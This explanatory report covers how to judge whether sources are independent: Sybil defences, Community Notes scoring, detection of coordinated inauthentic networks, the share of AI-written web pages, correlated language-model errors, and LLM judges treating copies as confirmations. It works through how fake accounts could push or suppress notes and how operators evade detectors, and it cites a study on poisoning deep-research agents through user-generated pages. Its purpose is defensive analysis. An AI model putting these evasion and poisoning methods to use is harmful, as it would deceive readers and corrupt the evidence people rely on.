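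Some attackers also persuade real users to befriend their fake accounts. Alvisi, Clement and colleagues report in *Communities, Random Walks, and Social Sybil Defense* that very crude attacks on the Chinese social network RenRen defeated these methods. The fake accounts mostly befriended real users and seldom linked to one another, so they formed no separate region to cut off. Yu had already warned that online friends may not know each other in real life, and that such links are too weak for these methods to rely on.

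Alvisi and colleagues propose a more modest goal. Simpler checks would first catch the crude fakes, and each user would then get a list of a chosen number of nearby accounts, ranked by trustworthiness. This suits someone who needs fifty reliable helpers, but it doesn't help much in judging a stranger from another community who has seen something important.

### Changing how votes count

A platform can also let everyone vote but give less weight to agreement that is easy to fake. Community Notes, on the social network X, does this for short notes that users write to correct or add context to posts. Other users rate each note, and a program looks for notes that people find helpful even when they usually disagree. It assumes that each rating is roughly:

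average rating + rater's generosity + note's quality + (rater's position × note's position)

The program estimates each note's quality and each rater's position from the ratings. No one defines the positions in advance, but people who rate notes alike end up with similar ones. X shows a note as helpful only if its estimated quality is high enough.

A simplified example, which ignores the average and the raters' generosity, has 100 raters at position +1 and 100 at position −1. Everyone at +1 rates a note helpful, which counts as 1, and everyone at −1 rates it unhelpful, which counts as 0. The note's quality plus its position must then equal 1, and its quality minus its position must equal 0, so both are 0.5. A second note that 80% of each group finds helpful has a quality of 0.8 and a position of 0.

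Now 1,000 false accounts join the first camp and praise the first note. In a plain vote, the first note's support would rise from 50% to 92% and overtake the second note's. But the first note's estimated quality stays at 0.5, because the first camp already supported it unanimously.

The attacker does better by joining the second camp. If 300 accounts first rate many notes the way that camp does and then praise this one, the camp's average rises to 0.75 and the note's quality to about 0.88. The rule makes an attack take more time and effort but doesn't prevent it. The real program also makes cautious estimates when it has few ratings, which this example leaves out.

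Blocking a note is easier than promoting one because the attacker only has to spoil its support in one camp. In simulations that Bao Tran Truong and colleagues published in 2025, a coordinated minority of 5% to 20% of raters could suppress helpful notes. Even without an attack, requiring broad agreement keeps most proposed notes from appearing. The requirement also offers little protection on subjects that don't divide people. Raters don't split into camps over smart wristbands, for example, so fake customers who praise one look like ordinary raters.

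Other systems give less weight to people who often vote together. In *quadratic funding*, a sponsor tops up donations so that a project receives the square of the sum of their square roots. One person who gives $100 produces $100, but a hundred people who give $1 each produce $10,000, so a donor has a strong reason to split $100 among a hundred false accounts. In 2019 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum, proposed limiting how much matching money any pair of donors can generate across all projects. This restrains accounts that always donate together, but a hundred accounts still make 4,950 pairs, each with its own limit. Gitcoin, which used such a rule to fund open-source software, also asked donors for evidence that they were distinct people.

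Discounting agreement also penalises honest sources that agree because they are right. This happened in Berti-Equille's experiments when the largest group of AI agents was also the most accurate.

Christiano (2016) observed in *Provably manipulation-resistant reputation systems* that many reputation systems are safe only because their operators keep the algorithm secret, avoid high stakes or use other information to find malicious users. The paper presents a system with a mathematical guarantee that holds under very pessimistic assumptions. X publishes the code for Community Notes so that outsiders can check it, but attackers can also use the code to test their attacks in advance.

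### Websites and the price of looking like many

On the open web, one party can create a new identity by setting up a new site, and a domain name often costs little more than ten dollars a year. PageRank uses links between sites as endorsements, but a newspaper may link to a site to expose it, some sites sell links, and commenters can often add their own. Even a sincere link doesn't show whether the two sites have different owners or whether the linked site got its information independently.

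Starting from a few trusted sites still helps against a cluster of new sites that cite only one another, because few paths lead from the trusted sites to the cluster, but it doesn't help when the trusted sites publish the attacker's text themselves. *How Companies Hijack AI Chatbots* (Phan Nay, 2026) describes a consultant who paid about US$80 for a press release that called his new book on search-engine optimisation "bestselling". Hundreds of sites carried the release, including those of the Associated Press, Yahoo and the Globe and Mail. When another consultant searched Google for bestselling books on the subject, Google's AI Overviews recommended the book and cited copies of the release as evidence.

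These sites are genuine and have different owners, so neither checking their certificates nor analyzing their links would have revealed a problem. A personhood check would have correctly confirmed that the consultant was one person. Press-release services employ fact-checkers who catch egregious lies, but this claim got through, and publishing it cost less than fifty cents per site.

The head of Liqing told CCTV that placing an article in China costs a few tens of yuan. At that price, placing all eleven Apollo-9 articles would cost a few hundred yuan, or less than $150. Eleven differently worded texts under different names are harder to recognise as the work of one author than hundreds of identical press releases.

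## How do investigators find accounts and sites that act together?

Besides comparing texts, researchers and platforms look for groups of accounts that behave too similarly to be independent. They compare which links the accounts share, when they post and whom they answer, because accounts run by the same person tend to be similar in these ways. Unlike a search for shared errors, this method doesn't require knowing which claims are true.

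### Acting together and hiding it

Many researchers start from the *Inauthentic Behavior* policy of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. The policy describes deception by a network of accounts, pages or groups that the same people control. This is *coordinated inauthentic behaviour* when "false identities are central to the operation" and the operators use adversarial methods to avoid detection or seem authentic. The policy applies whatever the accounts post, so a network of fake accounts that spreads a true claim also breaks it.

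Under this definition, the accounts act together and their operators hide who they are. Anyone who has the accounts' posts can measure how closely they act together. The posts seldom show that the operators are hiding their identity, so investigators usually need other evidence for that, such as who administers a page or who paid for its advertisements.

Rogers and Righetti (2025), in *Coordinated inauthentic behaviour on Facebook*, searched for accounts that repeatedly shared the same links almost simultaneously. They found some influence operations, but mostly media groups sharing news stories, activists sharing memes, and advertisers promoting gambling or scams. One influence operation left nearly the same pattern as the media groups. Rogers and Righetti could not tell authentic from inauthentic coordination until they looked at who was behind it. In one case from the 2021 German election,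 administrator lists showed that the same few people ran many fan groups for the right-wing party AfD.

A publisher that posts the same story on its ten local pages under its own name isn't deceiving anyone. But a reader who wants to know how many sources support the story should still count the ten pages as one, so for that purpose the first part of the definition matters more than the second.

Meta has changed its definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour several times. It no longer requires a network to mainly seek to manipulate public debate, and its list of banned deceptions no longer includes misleading users about how popular something is. Rogers and Righetti concluded that most of what Meta once called coordinated inauthentic behaviour could now stay on Facebook. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, uses a looser definition on its *Coordinated Inauthentic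 Behaviour* page, covering any accounts that work towards a shared goal, even if different people run them. Counts of such networks from different organisations are therefore hard to compare.

### From shared links to dense groups

An investigator first chooses a *trace*, a kind of behaviour that accounts might have in common, such as sharing links, using hashtags, posting near-identical text or posting at the same times. They then list which accounts shared which items and give rare items more weight, because two strangers are less likely to share the same obscure page than the day's biggest news story.

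Suppose that 10,000 accounts are discussing an election, and that Ana, Ben, Carla and Dev have each shared four links. Ana and Ben have three links in common, all to obscure pages, each shared by only five accounts. Their fourth links are to two different popular stories. Carla and Dev also have three links in common, but theirs are to popular stories, each shared by 2,000 accounts. Their fourth links are to two different obscure pages. By a plain count, the two pairs are equally similar, since each has three of four links in common.

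A common weighting, called TF-IDF, gives each link a weight of ln(all accounts ÷ accounts that shared it). An obscure page gets ln(10,000 ÷ 5), or 7.6, and a popular story gets ln(10,000 ÷ 2,000), or 1.6. The investigator then calculates the *cosine similarity* of each pair. When two accounts have the same total weight, as they do here, this is the sum of the squared weights of the links they share, divided by the sum for all the links of either account:

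Ana and Ben: (3 × 7.6²) ÷ (3 × 7.6² + 1.6²) = 0.99

Carla and Dev: (3 × 1.6²) ÷ (3 × 1.6² + 7.6²) = 0.12

Suppose Ana and Ben also posted each obscure link within a minute of each other. If each posted at a random time of day, this would happen about once in 720 times for one link and once in 370 million times for all three.

Two people are more likely to post the same links at nearly the same time if they read the same newsletter. Suppose it arrives at nine o'clock with three links, and its readers post each one at a random moment in the next ten minutes. Two readers would then post a given link within a minute of each other 19% of the time, and all three links 0.7% of the time. Among 200 honest readers, about 136 pairs would match on all three links without any plan, though their posts would still have a common origin.

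Once investigators have a similarity score for every pair of accounts, they draw a network and remove its weak connections. Cinus, Luceri and Minici (2024), in *Exposing Cross-Platform Coordinated Inauthentic Activity*, also remove accounts with low *eigenvector centrality*, a score that is high for accounts connected to many other well-connected accounts. They try many combinations of the two cut-offs and choose the point at which even the loosest remaining group becomes dense. Before this, they exclude accounts that shared fewer than ten different web links, as well as the rarest and most common web links. Someone then has to inspect the remaining groups, because a dense group could be a campaign, a newsroom or the readers of a newsletter.

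Operators can evade a method that looks at only one trace. If investigators instead flag any two accounts that match on at least one of several traces, operators can hide their group by also matching many strangers at random. *Detecting Coordinated Activities Through Temporal, Multiplex, and Collaborative Analysis* (Iannucci, Muratore and colleagues, 2026) keeps each trace in its own layer of the network and looks for groups across the layers. Each item shared by n accounts adds 1/(n−1) to the link between any two of them, so items shared by fewer accounts count more. Ana and Ben's three pages add 0.75, while Carla and Dev's three stories add 0.0015.

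Iannucci and colleagues also reduce these amounts as the time between the two posts grows. If the amount halved every ten minutes, for example, it would fall to 93% for posts a minute apart and to less than 2% for posts an hour apart. The rate can differ between traces, since people usually repost faster than they reply. In tests on campaigns with known members, this method identified the coordinating groups better than earlier methods.

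In *A Compression-Based Approach to Detecting Automated and Coordinated Behavior on Social Media*, Loru, Di Marco and colleagues (2026) use one measure of similarity for every trace. They write each account's activity as a string of text and compress the strings with gzip, an ordinary file-compression program. If two strings compress much better together than separately, the accounts have behaved similarly. The method needs no language model, so it also works for languages with little training data.

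### TikTok, X, Facebook and Telegram in 2024

Most of these methods come from research on Twitter, now X, where reposts and links are easy to count. TikTok users mostly post videos and seldom repost. *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior on TikTok* (Luceri, Salkar and colleagues, 2026) adapts these methods and applies them to 1.35 million videos about the 2024 US presidential election.

In one study, researchers found likely campaigns by looking for synchronised posting, similar stretches of speech, and reused video or audio. Some groups of accounts pushed the same political messages at the same time, and others produced near-copies of a video with AI-generated voices or an artificial split screen. In a version of the study based on 793,000 videos, Luceri, Salkar and colleagues (2025) noted other warning signs, such as almost identical usernames and accounts that swapped names with one another.

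Video replies, Duets and Stitches were less useful. A Duet places a user's video beside someone else's, and a Stitch plays part of someone else's video before the user's. People often use them to respond to celebrities and viral clips, so two strangers who react to the same famous video look connected. The 2025 version also found similar transcripts ineffective, whereas the published study found repeated speech segments useful. A trace's value can therefore depend on the data and how researchers measure it, even on a single platform.

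Cinus and colleagues looked for accounts that coordinated across platforms. They collected about 6 million posts by 178,000 accounts on X, 4.3 million messages from 15,500 Telegram channels, and 46,000 posts from 6,100 Facebook pages and groups, all dating from May and June 2024. They compared links across platforms but compared texts only within each platform, because Telegram chats and X posts differ too much in length and style.

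Cinus and colleagues found groups that systematically promoted Russian-affiliated media on both Telegram and X, and others that spread partisan or conspiratorial material within one platform. An investigator who looked only at X would have missed the matching activity on Telegram. The researchers had no list of known campaign accounts for these data, so they chose their cut-offs from the shape of the network and treated every account they had not flagged as an ordinary user. The flagged groups are therefore strongly suspected of coordinating, not confirmed, and their common preference for Russian media doesn't show who ran them.

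### What a control group changes

When coordination is rare, even an accurate method can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to a campaign, and a method flags 90% of the campaign accounts but also 1% of the ordinary ones. It will flag 90 campaign accounts and 999 ordinary ones, so only about 8% of the flagged accounts belong to the campaign. To estimate how often a method flags ordinary people, investigators need a control group of people who discussed the same subjects at the same time as the campaign.

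In 2023 Wang and colleagues studied Twitter accounts from state-backed campaigns. They added up the interactions between accounts belonging to different states and reported "intentional, strategic interaction amongst thirteen different states". The study had no control group, and its finding is disputed.

*Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) tested this claim on 26 campaigns from 16 countries, with control data for each from ordinary users who had posted about the same topics in the same period. The Iranian campaigns, for example, had 5,902 accounts and 37,232 controls. Adding up the interactions between states again made some pairs look suspicious. The joint Egyptian and Emirati campaigns seemed connected to Qatar's through retweets and replies, and Russia, China and Iran seemed to share similar material.

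They then measured how much attention each account paid to another state's campaign. For retweets, the score is:

(retweets of that campaign ÷ all the account's retweets) × (retweets of that campaign ÷ all the campaign's posts)

An account that has made 20 retweets, ten of them from a foreign campaign that wrote 100 posts, scores 0.5 × 0.1, or 0.05. An account that has made 1,000 retweets, ten of them from a campaign that wrote 10,000 posts, scores only 0.00001, because such a busy account could easily have come across ten of the campaign's posts by chance. Pantè and colleagues scored replies in the same way. They also compared accounts on five kinds of similarity: shared retweets, shared links, shared hashtags, similar text, and retweets made within ten seconds of the original post.

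The researchers ran 197 statistical tests to check whether accounts in the campaigns of two states had higher scores than the controls for those states. None was statistically significant. Only nine comparisons leaned towards coordination, and the lowest p-value among these was 0.39, meaning that a difference at least that large would appear 39% of the time if there were no coordination. For the Egyptian and Emirati campaigns and Qatar's, which had looked suspicious in the totals, the p-values were 0.49 for retweets and 0.44 for replies.

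The states may still have worked together. The tests compare whole groups of accounts, so they could miss a few accounts that helped a foreign campaign among thousands that did not. They would also miss governments that agreed on a message privately and then spread it in different words with different links. Pantè and colleagues also note that they had controls for only some known campaigns, and that choosing controls by hashtag can make the comparison group too broad or too narrow. But because ordinary users had similar connections, the ones Wang and colleagues counted can't establish that the states coordinated.

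### Seven invented journalists

Coordination between websites can be harder to measure, because independent editors may publish different articles by the same hidden author. On 8 October 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* described an Iranian campaign of this kind, which the company called "Bogus Bylines".

The operators invented seven journalists and offered their articles to online publications. They used ChatGPT to improve the articles and write the pitches to editors. OpenAI found nearly 100 articles, published or republished in about a dozen outlets between July 2025 and October 2026 (Antoniuk, 2026, *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*). Their subjects included the conflict between the United States and Iran. Most of the outlets were small or midsize, though one had nearly two million followers on Facebook.

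One of the outlets was the Middle East Monitor, a British site that published at least 21 articles by four of the invented authors. Another was the American site Daily Kos, where one of them posted in a section open to anyone, according to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026). A reader who found the same argument under four names in the Middle East Monitor and a fifth elsewhere might have counted five writers and two publications. The publications were real and separate, but the writers all belonged to one operation.

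A search for shared links or near-identical texts would probably have missed the articles. OpenAI could more easily connect the names because the operators had used its service to prepare the articles. Outsiders could also have followed up on the name "Michael Harrison", which had already appeared in an Iranian campaign that Meta stopped in March, according to Iran Journal's *Erfundene Journalisten* (2026).

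The same operation also posted comments on social media, and these followed a more familiar pattern. The accounts often commented within minutes of one another, and more than two dozen times they posted a series of hostile replies under posts by Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster based in Britain. The comments got few likes, and many of those came from the operation's own accounts. The comments were easier to detect than the articles but had less reach, scoring 2 on OpenAI's six-point scale while the articles scored 4.

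Antoniuk, NPR and Iran Journal all took the figure of nearly 100 articles from OpenAI, so their agreement doesn't corroborate it. The Daily Kos posts, which were still online when NPR reported on them, are separate evidence that at least one of the invented authors was published, but they don't show who was behind the name. OpenAI could not identify the operators, though it thought they resembled a commercial firm running a campaign for a client.

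Other operators build the websites themselves. Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) describes a network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria that set up local-looking news sites for several countries. It used language models to write original articles, mixed propaganda in with them, and made fake social media profiles for its invented reporters. In a Russian network aimed at Hungary, the operators created some Facebook pages months in advance, posted real news on them, and then renamed them all at the same time just before the campaign began. Simultaneous renaming can reveal coordination even when the pages have never posted the same text.

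### When every comment is different

Cinus and colleagues linked two accounts by their writing only if their average text similarity was at least 0.95. That works well for accounts that paste the same message, but an operator can now ask a language model for 500 comments that make the same point in different words. Bara's experiments had already shown that wording reveals little about origin when someone controls the wording. Lowering the threshold would catch more of these comments, but also more ordinary people who agree with one another.

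Meta found signs of generative AI in every influence network covered by its August 2026 report. In one of the simpler cases, 35 accounts run from Iran used AI to post about American politics, and some posed as everyday Americans, according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026).

Meta removed 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts belonging to a network run from Israel, apparently for several paying clients. The operators had connected groups of automated accounts to an AI service that wrote comments to suit each post. They called the arrangement "Mother-Child" because the automated accounts commented on a few main accounts to make them look popular. The comments could all be different, but they had to appear under the main accounts' posts to work, so an investigator could ignore the wording and compare which accounts each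 commenter responded to.

Operators can disguise other traces too, but this often makes the accounts less effective. Random delays would hide that Ana and Ben post at the same time, though not that they share three obscure links. Having each account link to a different copy of the page would hide that too. But platforms tend to promote material that many accounts share at once, so accounts that spread out their posts and links lose some of that promotion.

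AI-written text alone is a poor sign of coordination. Cinus and colleagues found that coordinated accounts used it significantly more than other accounts on Telegram, but less on Facebook. But AI can create new traces, such as the synthetic voices that Luceri and colleagues found on TikTok.

Meta says it detected the networks in its report through behaviour, technical indicators and network analysis, and that these methods still work against campaigns that use AI. The Record reported that Meta found another Iranian network, of about 300 accounts and pages, through coordinated behaviour and links to earlier operations. This is good evidence that AI-written text doesn't make a network undetectable. But Meta can describe only the networks it caught, so its report can't show what share of networks escapes detection. Operators are also trying to remove the technical evidence. One Iranian network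 aimed at African countries used proxy addresses and fresh devices so that its accounts would have little in common.

Outside researchers can't usually see addresses or devices, and they have lost some of their access to posts. Cinus and colleagues collected their Facebook data through CrowdTangle, a tool that Meta has since closed. The closure also disabled CooRnet, a program many researchers had used to find coordinated link-sharing on Facebook.

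## How independent are web pages when language models write many of them?

Most pages that repeat one another aren't part of a coordinated campaign. Newspapers have shared text openly for well over a century, and the same story in ten papers often comes from a single agency report. Language models make this kind of dependence harder to see. They also create a new kind, in which unrelated pages contain the same mistake even though nobody copied it.

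### How much news is copied

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales and colleagues looked for shared text in 200,000 English-language articles that 6,877 outlets published between 2017 and 2019, before ChatGPT existed. Their program cut the opening of each article into overlapping runs of five words. For each pair of articles, it divided the number of runs found in both by the number found in either. For example, two articles with 300 runs each that share 240 would score 240 ÷ 360, or 0.67. The program linked articles from different outlets when they scored about 0.6 or more.

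It linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-copy in another outlet. Most of the 12,243 groups of near-copies spanned only two outlets, but 165 groups spanned more than ten.

The researchers then sorted 150 of the linked pairs by cause. In 52 pairs, both outlets carried the same news-agency story. In 40, the outlets had the same owner and shared articles, and in 22 they had licensed the same column or broadcast material. In eight, both outlets reproduced the same press release, and in one, an outlet had republished the other's article. The remaining 27 were false matches caused by shared boilerplate such as login notices. Deleting lines that recurred in at least 20 articles removed nearly all of these errors and left the overall share at 18.9%. An AI assistant drafted the labels, but two of the researchers checked 100 pairs blind and agreed every time on whether a pair was dependent.

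The true share of near-copies is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the archive it came from. If a sampled article had one copy elsewhere in the archive, there was a 28% chance that the sample also included that copy. With five copies, the chance of including at least one was 81%. The program also missed articles that a journalist had rewritten from agency reports. Metales and colleagues cite a 2008 study of British national newspapers by Lewis and colleagues, in which most press articles relied wholly or mainly on agency or public-relations material.

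### Rewording costs almost nothing

Changing one word in a sentence alters as many as five of its five-word runs, so changing every fifth word leaves no run intact. Rewording a whole article this way used to take some effort, but a language model can now do it in seconds.

Metales and colleagues made two kinds of copy from 200 articles. For the first, they edited each article as a local paper might, removing the agency credit and the first line and cutting the last 30%. The program linked 92% of these copies to their originals. For the second, they asked three models (phi4, Llama 3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) to retell each article in their own words while keeping every fact, name and number. The program linked none of these 600 rewrites to their originals.

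The researchers then tried a test that ignores wording and compares the names, dates, figures and quotations in two reports. It treats the later report as a copy if fewer than 40% of its items are missing from the earlier one. Suppose the first report of a bridge closure mentions the mayor, an engineer, the date and the cost of repairs. A rewrite will contain the same four items, so none of them will be new. A reporter who went to the bridge would probably also name a stranded driver or a local shopkeeper.

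This test caught 91% of phi4's rewrites, 90% of Gemini's and 81% of Llama's. It wrongly flagged only one of 100 pairs that the researchers judged to be independent reports of the same event. When they prompted phi4 to add a few invented names and quotations, the test still caught 74% of its rewrites. It would presumably catch fewer if the model also dropped the original names.

The test was much worse at recognising when two ordinary news reports were based on a shared source. It flagged only 17% of 63 such pairs, because a journalist who reworks an agency story or a press release usually adds names and figures. In the typical pair, 57% of the later report's items were new, compared with 68% for independent reports.

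The older method, matching five-word runs, did better on these pairs because journalists often keep whole passages of the original. Given a derived report and an independent one, it ranked the derived report as more similar to its counterpart about 90% of the time, compared with a little over 60% for the name-based test. Comparing the meaning of whole articles was not a good substitute, because independent reports of the same event also mean nearly the same thing. A reader would therefore need both five-word matching and the name-based test, and could still miss a derived article that a journalist had thoroughly reworded and added to.

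### Mistakes that nobody copied

Two site owners who don't know each other may each ask a chatbot for an article on the same subject. If the chatbots' models tend to make the same mistake, both pages may contain it. Shared mistakes are usually a sign of copying, but here neither owner copied the other.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how often models make the same mistake. They compared 71 models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with one right and three wrong answers. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, while random choices would match a third of the time. For a second set of 349 models, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, against 13% for random choice.

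Models from the same company made more similar mistakes. The more accurate two models were, the more often their mistakes also matched, even when they had different makers and designs. The models in this study are now old. If the pattern has continued, newer models make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

Suppose two models are each right 80% of the time. If they err independently and choose wrong answers at random, they are both right on 64% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so when they agree they are right 98% of the time. Now suppose they find the same questions hard, so that both are wrong on 15% of questions, and their wrong answers match 60% of the time. They are then both right on 75% of questions and give the same wrong answer on 9%, so when they agree they are right only 89% of the time.

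Some of this similarity may come from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others and some answer keys contain errors. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with Claude models on 46 hard science questions, accounting for each model's preference for particular options. The models still shared some wrong answers that they gave consistently, but the sample was too small to establish much. On one question, all four models tested chose the same answer instead of the listed one, so the key may have been wrong.

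Agreement among models from different companies can still be good evidence. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) tested four models from different families. They were never unanimously wrong on 530 mathematics problems, and were unanimously wrong on only six of 198 hard science questions. The researchers judged four of those six to be real errors and traced each to a shared convention or assumption. In one, every model gave the energy released per mole, while the expected answer was per gram.

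The most likely source of such habits is the text the models share. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (2026) describes a test in which four families of models answered questions about 300 writing systems. Their answers deviated from the expected rates in almost the same directions and by almost the same amounts. The study attributes this to training on the same web, though the models' developers also use similar training methods.

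All of these studies tested models on set questions, so they don't show how often published pages share errors. *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet* (Dolezal, Alam and colleagues, 2026) compared actual pages and found that AI-written ones were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other pages. Average similarity was still low in both groups (0.07 for AI-written pages and 0.05 for the others, where 1 means identical). People may also use AI for a narrower range of subjects, which would make the pages more alike even if the models wrote no more uniformly than people do.

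### Many searches, few pages

An AI agent that researches a question may run dozens of searches and still keep finding the same pages. In *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026) gave 176 questions on 11 topics to three open-source research agents (STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink) and measured how often the agents retrieved pages from sites with user-generated content, such as Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia.

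These pages made up 17% to 23% of everything the agents retrieved, and some came up repeatedly. OmniThink retrieved one YouTube video for 11 questions comparing products. STORM found 163 user-written pages that each appeared for at least two questions on the same topic, including 48 about cancelling a Comcast subscription.

Commercial agents differed greatly in how often they cited user-written pages. Such pages made up 12.1% of the citations in reports by Google's Gemini Deep Research, which cited one video on cancelling an Xfinity subscription 19 times. OpenAI's Deep Research cited only three such pages in all 176 reports, though it may have read more, since the researchers could see only its citations.

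Some repetition was inevitable because many of the questions were rewordings of one another. The researchers had also chosen topics where people often rely on advice from other users. On weight-loss supplements, the agents found at most one recurring user-written page. The repetition still matters to anyone who asks an agent the same question in several ways and treats matching answers as confirmation. Switching agents may not help much, because the three open-source agents all used Google results, and STORM and Co-STORM shared 37 recurring pages.

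### How much of the web do models write?

Estimates of AI's share of the web range from 10% to 50%, mainly because researchers have counted different pages.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, estimated the AI-generated share of all web pages, old and new, from more than five million pages in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used English-language pages from the same archive for the Pew Research Center. Dolezal and colleagues sampled pages that had just appeared in the Internet Archive. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing agency Graphite, covers only articles and lists, and counts only those that are mainly AI-written. The other estimates include pages that a person wrote and AI edited.

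| Estimate | Pages counted | AI share |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Visokay and colleagues | English only, August 2026 | 33% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026, with a date after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | New English pages, first half of 2025 | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists, early 2026 | 50% |

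All four groups relied on detectors, which are programs that look for patterns of wording typical of AI. Detectors make two kinds of error, and researchers can correct for both if they know how common each is:

true share = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this correction. To estimate false alarms, they ran their main detector, Open Pangram, on pages archived before 2022, when AI had written almost nothing on the web. It flagged 4.5% of the English-only pages and 28.5% of the pages that mixed English with another language. To estimate misses, they ran it on texts known to be AI-written. It caught about 72% of the English texts on one standard test, but only 36% of the texts in other languages, so the figures for other languages are less certain.

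Bestvater and colleagues also used Open Pangram, but they set their own cut-off and did not correct for the AI-written pages it missed. Their false-alarm rate was about 1%. If the true share were 33%, their figure of 10% would mean that their detector caught fewer than three in ten AI-written pages. The two groups also counted different pages, because Visokay and colleagues left out any with under 500 characters of main text. It is unclear how much each difference contributes to the gap.

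The two estimates of 35% both depend on detectors from the same company, Pangram, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than it seems. Visokay and colleagues found that Pangram's open and commercial detectors tended to miss the same texts, and they left the commercial one out of their estimate to avoid counting the same evidence twice. The Pew figure also covers only pages with a publication date in their code. According to the methodology published with the essay, these are 10% to 15% of the total and not a random selection.

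Graphite provides a better check because it averaged the results of detectors from three companies, which all showed a similar trend. Each detector wrongly flagged fewer than 2% of articles published before ChatGPT as AI-written. On average, each missed fewer than 2% of the 6,000 articles that Graphite had generated with recent models. But Graphite didn't test AI drafts that a person had edited, and Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026) points out that many articles now mix human and AI writing.

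Graphite found that AI's share of new articles has stayed near half since early 2025. Visokay and colleagues found that its share of all pages has been rising by about 8 percentage points a year. Both can be true, because AI's share of all pages rises as new pages join older ones written almost entirely without AI.

AI-written pages are also unevenly distributed. Visokay and colleagues estimate that they make up 29.5% of pages on .com sites but only about 6% on American government and university sites. The share was 11.6% on the sites that other important sites link to most and 27.5% on the least connected sites, which include small businesses and personal pages. An agent looking up an obscure local firm is therefore more likely to find AI-written text than one looking up a tax rule.

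### When models cite machine-written pages

AI search tools sometimes cite AI-written pages. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A Pangram detector classified about 16% of the cited sources as AI-generated. But Graphite reports from a separate study that articles written mainly by AI largely don't appear in Google or ChatGPT. The studies may have covered different kinds of questions and pages, but the first shows that the tools don't reliably exclude AI-written pages.

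This can make a model's mistake look like an outside source. Suppose that a model gives the wrong year for a treaty in an article, and a website publishes it. Another model, trained on much the same text, is inclined to give the same wrong year. It searches the web, finds the article and cites it. The user sees an answer supported by a source, although the mistake in both may come from the same training text. If someone puts that answer on a new page, the next search will find two sources. Later models may also learn the mistake, since developers train them on text from Common Crawl. Lian Yunbo warned about this "synthetic consensus".

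### When a machine-written page is independent

A page can be AI-written and still contain new evidence. For example, a night guard who knows little English might see a warehouse burning, describe the fire to a chatbot in Portuguese, and post the article it writes for her. An AI-text detector would probably flag the article, but her observation is as independent as if she had written every word herself. A press release retyped by a reporter would pass the detector but add no new evidence.

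Current detectors can't separate these cases. Visokay and colleagues tried Open Pangram on 258 essays and scientific texts that people had written together with a language model, and it flagged 94% of them. It couldn't determine whether the ideas came from the person or the model. A high share of AI text also doesn't necessarily mean that pages are less accurate. Dolezal and colleagues had people check factual claims from their sample and found no significant rise in errors as AI-written text became more common, though with only 33 monthly samples they could have missed a small one.

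Even the guard's article may be only partly independent. If the chatbot added a paragraph on the warehouse's history, it drew on its training or on other pages, and may have repeated a mistake found in many other articles. Her article is then an independent source for the fire but not for the year the warehouse opened.

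## Do language models count copies as confirmations?

An ideal reader would give exact copies of a report no weight, but people give them some. In 2019, Enke and Zimmermann published a study of *correlation neglect*, the tendency to treat reports with a shared origin as if they were separate. The same year, Yousif, Aboody and Keil described an "illusion of consensus", in which people fail to distinguish agreement among several sources from repetition of a single one. Shao and colleagues cite both errors to explain why people tell language models to count each source once.

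Repetition also sways people more directly. Schuster, Gautam and Markert note in *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) that people rate a statement as more accurate if they have seen it before, whether or not it is true, and that this effect can outweigh the credibility of the source. It can occur even when a reader never counts the sources, so it differs from correlation neglect, which is a mistake in counting them. Experiments with language models have found signs of both errors, but the results vary greatly with the model and with the information in the prompt about each report's origin.

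### One report, then ten copies

In *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales and colleagues followed their study of copied news by testing four models as judges: the small models Llama 3.2 and phi4, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro. All four are now old. The claims were about invented people, and the researchers decided which were true, so the judges could not know the answers from their training.

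Each judge received a claim alone, in one report, or in three, five or ten identical reports from different invented outlets, and answered "True" or "False". In some versions, the claim appeared in three reports with different wording. In others, the reports came with a note that they were all reprints of one wire story and counted as one source. The table shows how often each judge accepted the 80 false claims.

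| Reports shown | Llama 3.2 | phi4 | Gemini Flash | Gemini Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 6% | 21% | 93% | 64% |
| Three copies | 71% | 90% | 100% | 76% |
| Five copies | 55% | 78% | 100% | 86% |
| Ten copies | 44% | 50% | 100% | 85% |
| Three different wordings | 34% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Three copies, with the note | 74% | 82% | 79% | 0% |
| Ten copies, with the note | 51% | 57% | 20% | 0% |

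With no report, the judges accepted at most 1% of the claims. Three copies made Llama accept 52 claims that it had rejected after one report, and it rejected none that it had accepted. If the judges had given copies no weight, the first four rows would match. When all three copies carried the same outlet's name, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%. Llama therefore responded to the number of outlets, and phi4 to both the outlets and the repetition.

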